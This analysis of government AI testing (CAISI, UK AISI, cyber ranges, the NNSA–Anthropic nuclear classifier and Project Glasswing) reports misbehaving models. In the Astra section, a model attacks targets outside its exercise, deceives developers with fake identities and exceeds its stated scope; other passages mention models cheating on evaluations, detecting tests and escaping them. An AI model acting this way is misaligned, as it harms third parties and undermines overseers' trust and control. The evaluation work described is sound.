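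Some test questions cannot be put on an ordinary company server because the questions themselves would reveal secrets. CAISI says its agreements support testing in classified environments. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The taskforce gives CAISI, a small institute in the Commerce Department, access to people who know about weapons and foreign intelligence services.

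The testers then report to the developer, which may strengthen a safeguard, delay the release, or disagree with the finding and proceed as planned. CAISI and UK AISI can inform other parts of their governments but cannot stop the release themselves.

CAISI says its agreements are "driving voluntary product improvements", though its May announcement gives no example. OpenAI described one in September 2025. CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent's instructions could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

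This was a real improvement, but an easy one for OpenAI to make. CAISI had early access to the system but found the flaws in the released product, so fixing them did not delay a launch. OpenAI also had a strong incentive to fix them because they threatened its own customers. The case is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a developer has missed, but much weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a finding that would delay a profitable release by months.

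### The 32-step attack

UK AISI's best-known cyber range is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and spans four network sections and about twenty machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the multi-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

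The simulation starts after the intruder has entered the network, and it leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Nobody monitors the network, it has no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure that the attack could be completed. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

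The institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model within weeks. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which represents a network that controls industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. The earlier checkpoint had become stuck in the office part of the network before it reached the industrial part.

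### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are few, and a confidence interval shows how few. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of finishing on every attempt, and that one attempt does not affect another. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is then

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value of *p* at which 3 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the value at which 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving for both gives 7% and 65%. The same calculation for the other results on The Last Ones gives these ranges:

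| Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45% |

The improvement from 3 to 6 successes could therefore be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, a gap of three or more would occur about 37% of the time. To detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% four times out of five, the testers would need more than forty attempts with each version. The results on The Last Ones alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint was better, but it probably was, since it also solved Cooling Tower.

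A single success still shows that a model can complete the attack, so UK AISI's main claim about Mythos Preview does not depend on the exact success rate. An attacker can also try again, and at a success rate of 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

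Repeated attempts are cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC figure from March 2026 of about £65 for one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. The best public model at that time completed more than half of the attack, nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, but no public model could finish it. If a later model cost the same and succeeded three times in ten, an attacker would spend a little over £200 per success on average. A real crime would cost more, since this estimate leaves out getting into the network.

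The intervals reflect only random variation between attempts on one network. Even a thousand attempts at The Last Ones would not show how a model would perform on a network with a different layout.

UK AISI has a larger set of shorter tasks, which it uses to measure how quickly models improve. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a margin too large for the institute to measure reliably. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens.

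### Astra's unsanctioned attacks

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examined whether a model would attack a network when told not to, rather than whether it could do so on request. This question had become urgent after AI agents broke out of several companies' tests that summer. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It gave Astra an ordinary hacking exercise and used other language models to simulate everything Astra did and saw, so no action reached a real system. The classifiers that normally block hacking were off.

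The testers watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. Astra completed one against targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It created false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused, so the 29.2% partly reflects how the testers set up the exercise. But Astra still occasionally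 carried out a full attack after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

UK AISI thinks the study's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. It concluded that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such an attempt. The institute also acknowledged that it knew what to look for only because of earlier incidents. Finding a kind of misbehaviour that no previous model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

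OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, and UK AISI published these results on 28 September. OpenAI could use the findings before the launch, but customers could not use them when deciding whether to adopt the model in its first weeks.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their usual cyber tests.

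Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It also took ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known vulnerability in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice. The leading models did so in 20 tasks on average. This gap is much stronger evidence of a difference in ability than Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones.

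Kimi K3's disadvantage may matter less to a criminal than these scores suggest. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, whereas Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its own safeguards. A criminal without special access may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the parameters. The institutes had no announced agreement with Moonshot that would have let them ask for a delay or better safeguards. Once the parameters were public, Moonshot could have done little even if it had been willing to help. The assessment could warn defenders about what was coming without giving them more time to prepare.

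A test of a closed American model also gives defenders a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download within a year. UK AISI found that two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps in July, against 16 for Opus 4.6 in April's results, is fairly consistent with that lag.

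### The criticisms and the record

Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the large technology companies. She thought the May agreements could help, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said they would let it expand its work. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. UK AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. These totals give only a rough idea of how much work the institutes do, because an evaluation can be anything from a brief check to months of work.

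The shortage of computing affects results. UK AISI stopped each attempt at The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still improving as it used more. A well-funded attacker could continue past that limit, so a tester with a small budget will tend to underestimate the danger. Tests can also overestimate a model's skill. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may look more skilled than it is. Staff must spend time reading long records of what the model did to find these cases.

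CAISI is easier to criticize for secrecy than UK AISI. It has announced its agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders cannot check whether developers must grant access, or how early. UK AISI publishes many of its results and releases Inspect, its testing software, for free. Rost rates its accountability as "adequate" for these reasons, but points out that no one is required to tell Parliament or the public if a developer refuses early access. Keeping hacking methods secret does not require withholding the general terms of an agreement or a list of the models tested.

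Rost's harshest rating, "failing", is for UK AISI's lack of power. The institute cannot demand access, require a change or block a release, and a developer can withdraw at any time. It does not claim these powers, and describes its role as evaluating models and bringing risks to light before they reach the public. Whether this lack of power counts as failure depends on whether anyone with power acts on the institute's findings. Governments have other means. For example, the US executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA a classified benchmark for deciding which models need closer attention.

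A power to block releases would also raise the stakes of each test, and the tests may not be reliable enough for that. A regulator that blocked a model because it succeeded in three of ten attempts would have to defend a confidence interval for the success rate of 7% to 65%. Rost himself argues that compulsory testing would be necessary but insufficient, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A power only to demand access and time for testing would not require such precise results, and it would address the more basic weakness that a developer with something to hide could decline the test.

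The objection about legitimacy is that these institutes have no democratic mandate. Ministers created UK AISI by their own decision and, as Rost notes, its remit changed twice in fifteen months. It no longer covers bias and discrimination. In the United States, the commerce secretary changed CAISI's name and mission in a similar way. This is a practical problem as well as a constitutional one, because developers and foreign partners cannot rely on a body that the next minister may redirect. The objection has less force if the body only measures what models can do. Reporting how often a model broke into a simulated network requires competence and honesty more than a statute, but the case for a statute becomes much stronger if the results determine who may use the model.

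Rost also says that the international network of institutes increasingly existed in name only because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. Later events partly contradict this. Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 together, and the network met in Seoul that same month to discuss good testing practice. Rost acknowledges that his ratings are one analyst's judgements, and six cases cannot show whether weak institutions or powerful models cause the problems he describes.

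### The position in December 2026

After models began to finish The Last Ones, UK AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company with sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and the designers did not plant a route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

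On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The exact 95% confidence interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts is 74% to 100%, so this result is far less ambiguous than those on The Last Ones. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

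A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start of the test than the testers had intended, though no login credentials. Nobody was defending the network, and the models' cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI plans to correct the error and to test separately how models perform from outside the network and from inside it. The models also formed their own hypotheses about the network and built tools to test them, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. UK AISI therefore suspects that the models can do more than it measured.

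The NCSC called the performance "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and warned that intruders could now compromise some British business networks. It told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take old systems offline. Peter Haigh, a senior technology official there, said the urgency was new, although the advice was not.

GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards, with extra security checks for customers who wanted wider access. The day before publication, after seeing the findings, the Prime Minister said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control.

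The institutes in both countries still depended on developers' consent. Five developers had announced agreements with the American institute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The British institute expected models from developers without such agreements to catch up soon. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* attributes to UK AISI an estimate that open-weight models could have comparable hacking abilities in 2027. If the gap of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April of that year.

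## Nuclear weapons knowledge and the filter built by the NNSA and Anthropic

UK AISI needs no classified information to tell whether a model has broken into a simulated network. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon is harder, because the facts needed to check the answer are classified. The Atomic Energy Act treats most information about nuclear weapon design as "restricted data" from the moment anyone produces it, and the US government may share it only with people who have the right clearance.

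OpenAI met this limit when it assessed its o1 model in December 2024. In the system card, a report on the model's risks, OpenAI concluded from unclassified information that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It added that it could not assess certain steps in weapons development without classified information, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

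Specialists at the NNSA, which is part of the Department of Energy, knew which details were dangerous but could not see what people were asking commercial models. Anthropic could see its own customers' questions but had to protect their data.

### How the NNSA and Anthropic built the filter

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, trying to make the model give dangerous answers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they did this in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme that ran until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

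Both sides had other reasons to cooperate. The NNSA wanted to use AI in its own work, and developers were competing for government contracts. A week before Anthropic announced the tests, it had partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. That October, President Biden had also told the Energy Department to test AI models in classified settings. Axios questioned whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This one did, which suggests that it, like CAISI's early agreements, did not depend on fear of new AI legislation.

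After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company. This solved much of the secrecy problem, because engineers can look for the indicators without learning all the reasons they suggest weapons development.

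Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it without exposing users' conversations or real weapons secrets, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each score matched the correct label. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

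By August 2025 the classifier was monitoring part of Claude's live traffic as an experiment. When it flagged several conversations, a second system summarised and reviewed them together, using the context to judge whether they were harmless.

### What zero false alarms can show

On the synthetic prompts, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the weapons queries and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

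Anthropic's announcement did not give the number of benign prompts, but it can be estimated from the percentages. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and its overall error rate was 3.8%, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. Out of 300 prompts, roughly 220 would be harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

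A clean result on 80 benign prompts does not prove that the false-alarm rate is zero. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a benign conversation with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent benign prompts without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

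Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

With 80 benign prompts, this is about 3.7%. Even if all 300 prompts had been benign, the bound would still have been 1%.

A rate of 3.7% would produce 37,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The true rate could be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 3.7%. If ten more conversations were real attempts to get help with a weapon, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them, and a reviewer would find about one real case in every 3,900 flags. Anthropic would need about 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 100 in a million.

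Most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with nuclear science, and the classifier should rarely flag those. If one conversation in a thousand concerned a nuclear subject, the same bound implies at most about 37 false alarms from nuclear conversations per million conversations, which Anthropic could easily review. The result is good enough for a first monitoring tool, but it does not support the company's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate discussions.

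Soon after the live trial began, events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic says the summarising step correctly identified these as harmless. The bound of 3/*n* holds only for conversations like the test prompts, and the company acknowledges that real traffic was more complex and surprising than its synthetic examples.

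The detection rate is also uncertain. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of about 220 harmful prompts, so the 95% interval for the share missed is about 3 to 9%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the same prompts served both purposes, the scores overstate its accuracy. Questions from a real weapons programme would also be more carefully disguised than test prompts might be.

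Persistence helps an attacker less here than it did in UK AISI's simulated networks. Each weapons question gives the classifier another chance to flag the attacker, and a single flag may be enough to prompt a review of the account. But this protection depends on how much traffic Anthropic monitors, and it disappears if the attacker opens a new account each time.

In one encouraging result from live use, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers entered during routine work without knowing the classifier was running. But the company did not say how many such prompts there were or whether any got through.

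### Adoption by other developers

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, so that others could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

There is little public evidence that other developers have adopted the filter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, published in January 2026, links to Anthropic's work as an example of a possible safeguard but does not report that another member had adopted it. It describes "substantial uncertainty" about which further measures are needed and which industry should take them. It also says that secrecy remains a significant barrier for developers trying to design tests and set risk thresholds.

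This silence is only weak evidence that nobody copied the filter. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, publications about AI and nuclear threats may spread dangerous information, so the Forum releases material only after experts have reviewed it. That caution is sensible for a filter's contents, but members could name the companies that use one without revealing anything dangerous.

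The partnership became less certain in March 2026. President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic could keep running the existing classifier without the agency, but it would need help from people with clearances to update the indicators or test new models against classified knowledge.

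Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, that Anthropic was also recruiting analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm.

### Knowledge and nuclear material

Specialists in nuclear security doubt that lack of knowledge is the main thing stopping terrorists from building a bomb. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that a group without state backing might be able to build a crude device using public information, but that its main obstacle would be getting the nuclear material. The most strictly protected category begins at 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%, and states keep most of it behind armed guards and fortified barriers. The Frontier Model Forum agrees, and suggests that strengthening nuclear facilities may do more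 good than focusing on what AI models can do.

This argument is strong for terrorists but weaker for governments. A state that can produce its own material still has to design a weapon, and a model that corrected its mistakes could save it time. Both publications also came from workshops that deliberately set weapon design aside because progress on it would have required classified information, so they are poor evidence of how much a model could help a state's designers.

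The NNSA's tests could have helped settle the question, but Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude had revealed anything dangerous or the filter was purely a precaution. A precaution would still be reasonable, because models are improving and the filter appears to have few drawbacks.

Case Lackner and Kara also point out that a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on an open-weight model. They conclude that the people who run and regulate nuclear sites will have most of the responsibility for protecting them.

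### Outside checks and user data

Outsiders cannot verify much of the filter's performance, because the indicators are not public and the main published figures come from Anthropic. The NNSA checked the labels, and few bodies are better qualified to do so, but it was not fully independent because it also helped build the filter.

Developers have allowed closer inspection in other cases. CyberScoop reports that companies gave CAISI and UK AISI access to their models, classifiers and training data so that government researchers could look for ways around the safeguards. Cleared staff from another agency or a national laboratory could similarly examine the nuclear filter and publish only the error rates. The number of benign prompts is not a weapons secret either, and publishing it would have made the arithmetic above unnecessary.

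Anthropic says the NNSA checked the filter with synthetic prompts, so the agency did not need to read customers' conversations. This is a good answer to privacy concerns about the development stage, but Anthropic did not explain in its announcement when it would report a suspicious conversation in live use to the government. It did pass information to the authorities in the GTG-1002 espionage case, and would presumably do so again if it found someone trying to build a nuclear weapon. Users would learn more from a published rule for such reports than from the assurance about testing.

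### Why agreement was easier than in hacking

Millions of people have good reasons to ask about nuclear physics. Students need to understand fission, doctors use radioactive isotopes, and engineers run power stations. Hardly any of them need to know how to make a warhead work. Those who do need to know mostly work for governments, on classified systems, and have no reason to ask a public chatbot. A developer can therefore block the most dangerous part of the subject without losing many customers.

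The NNSA could give Anthropic a list that separated weapons development from ordinary nuclear work by subject. This is harder in hacking, where defenders and attackers often want the same answer, so a filter that blocked the dangerous part would also block many legitimate customers.

The NNSA also had no reason to want the public version of Claude to know more about weapons. It does want AI for its own weapons work, and the Department of Energy's *AI* describes plans to use the technology throughout the life of a nuclear weapon, from finding new materials to design and manufacture. But the NNSA can do this on its own secure systems, which a filter on public conversations doesn't affect. By contrast, an intelligence agency that exploits a software flaw is worse off when a developer helps the public fix it.

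Mistakes are also less immediately dangerous in the nuclear case. Someone who gets a forbidden answer past the filter still has to obtain or produce the nuclear material, which is expensive and hard to hide, whereas working attack code may be usable the same day. The NNSA and Anthropic could therefore begin with an experimental filter that missed about one weapons query in twenty. A filter for attack code with the same miss rate would let through many answers that were ready to use.

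Anthropic suggested that other areas of national security could copy the partnership. That seems plausible where a dangerous subject has few legitimate users and a government already knows at what point information becomes dangerous, but even nuclear security does not always meet those conditions. The experts in the Vienna workshops were most worried that a model could combine public documents, such as licence applications and environmental reports, to find a nuclear plant's weak points. They also feared that it could write code to disable the alarms around a plant. Each document may be harmless by itself, and the plant's own security staff might ask for the same analysis, so a filter would again have to handle requests that could be either legitimate or harmful.

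## Claude Mythos Preview and release to selected defenders

A filter can separate nuclear weapons work from ordinary nuclear science by subject, but it cannot separate hacking from defensive security work this way. In April 2026 Anthropic tried restricting who could use a model instead. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to about fifty trusted partners, organisations that receive a restricted model before, or instead of, everyone else.

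### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out the company's evidence on 7 April in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They reported that the model could find zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest one it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

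The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had a final copy judge whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

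Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched those flaws, so the exploits did not threaten up-to-date users. In another test, on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 had never done. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking and attributed these abilities to general progress in coding and reasoning.

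Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are short codes computed from the documents it was keeping secret. Once it releases a document, anyone can recompute the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the same text in April, but not that the flaw is serious.

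### What outsiders confirmed and disputed

Mozilla supplied some of the best outside evidence. According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The model also did clearly better than earlier models in UK AISI's simulated attacks.

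The model's severity ratings were less reliable. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers. The model had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that severely. Some maintainers may play down flaws in their own code, but the reviewers' results also suggest that the model overstates severity.

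Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202. He pointed to curl, a data-transfer program led by Daniel Stenberg, in which Mythos had reported five flaws. Three were false alarms and one was a harmless bug. In June the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

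These are good reasons to distrust the severity figures and the bookkeeping, but they do little to weaken the main claim. Garrity considers tools like Claude extremely useful for finding vulnerabilities, and Mozilla is unlikely to have fixed 271 vulnerabilities that weren't real.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the partnership Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

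Partners were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits mostly paid for finding more flaws, while the much smaller cash donations could pay people to handle the resulting reports. Anthropic acknowledged in May that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. In August it announced another $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software.

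On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new organisations came from more than fifteen countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

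In about the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports a later total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that over 9,300 patches had been released by then, about 7% of the flaws found.

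Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, because the partner figures came from only 33 organisations. That multiplier is doubtful, since partners with many flaws to report may have been more likely to respond. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the organisations classified their findings in different ways, so the 7% is also rough.

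### Which agencies had access

In April Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but it did not name the officials or any partner agency. RTTNews (2026) reported that the first fifty partners included some US government agencies, also without naming them. President Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, so any agency that had access got it either as an exception to that instruction or despite it.

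Britain's access is better documented, because UK AISI published its test results in April. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had access by the June expansion. ENISA had apparently waited about two months for a model that some American banks and software companies already had. During that time, a defensive agency without the model could warn the companies it advised but could not use the model to examine their software.

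### The head start

Glasswing restricts the model's release to give defenders time to repair existing software before attackers have equally good tools. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because software developers will remove flaws before they ship new code. Until then, attackers may gain more if AI developers release their models carelessly.

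Let *L* be the time between the defenders' access and the attackers', and *T* the time a defender needs to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. The defender's margin is then

*L* − *T*.

Suppose the lead is four months. A bank that needs a total of two months to fix a flaw finishes two months before attackers can find it with an equal model. A water company that needs six months is exposed for two months, even though the same flaw came to light on the same day. The lead still shortens the water company's exposure.

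A published patch can make matters worse for the water company, because attackers can compare the old and new code, which often leads them to the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the time before users install a published fix the "patch gap". If the software's maker publishes the patch after one month, the bank has a gap of one month and the water company a gap of five. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to turn a public fix into an attack, and Mythos Preview can do it faster. The water company could therefore face attacks from the second month, long before criminals have a model that could have found the flaw unaided. Early discovery may leave a slow organisation worse off, at least for flaws that nobody else would have found soon.

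Four months is a plausible lead, though perhaps a short one. Anthropic expected many other developers to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and UK AISI's comparisons put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already completed one of the same simulated attacks by May, but criminals can use a rival developer's model for attacks only if they can steal it or get around its safeguards.

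Patching times are harder to establish. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That covers writing a fix, not installing it everywhere, and an average of finished patches would leave out flaws still waiting for one. In open-source software, maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported flaws. Openwall (2026), a mailing-list host used by security specialists, carried the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Anthropic (2026) gave totals of 5,087 reported and 629 patched on 2 November.

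Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an outside check will be false alarms. Even so, a lead of several months is too short for many volunteer projects.

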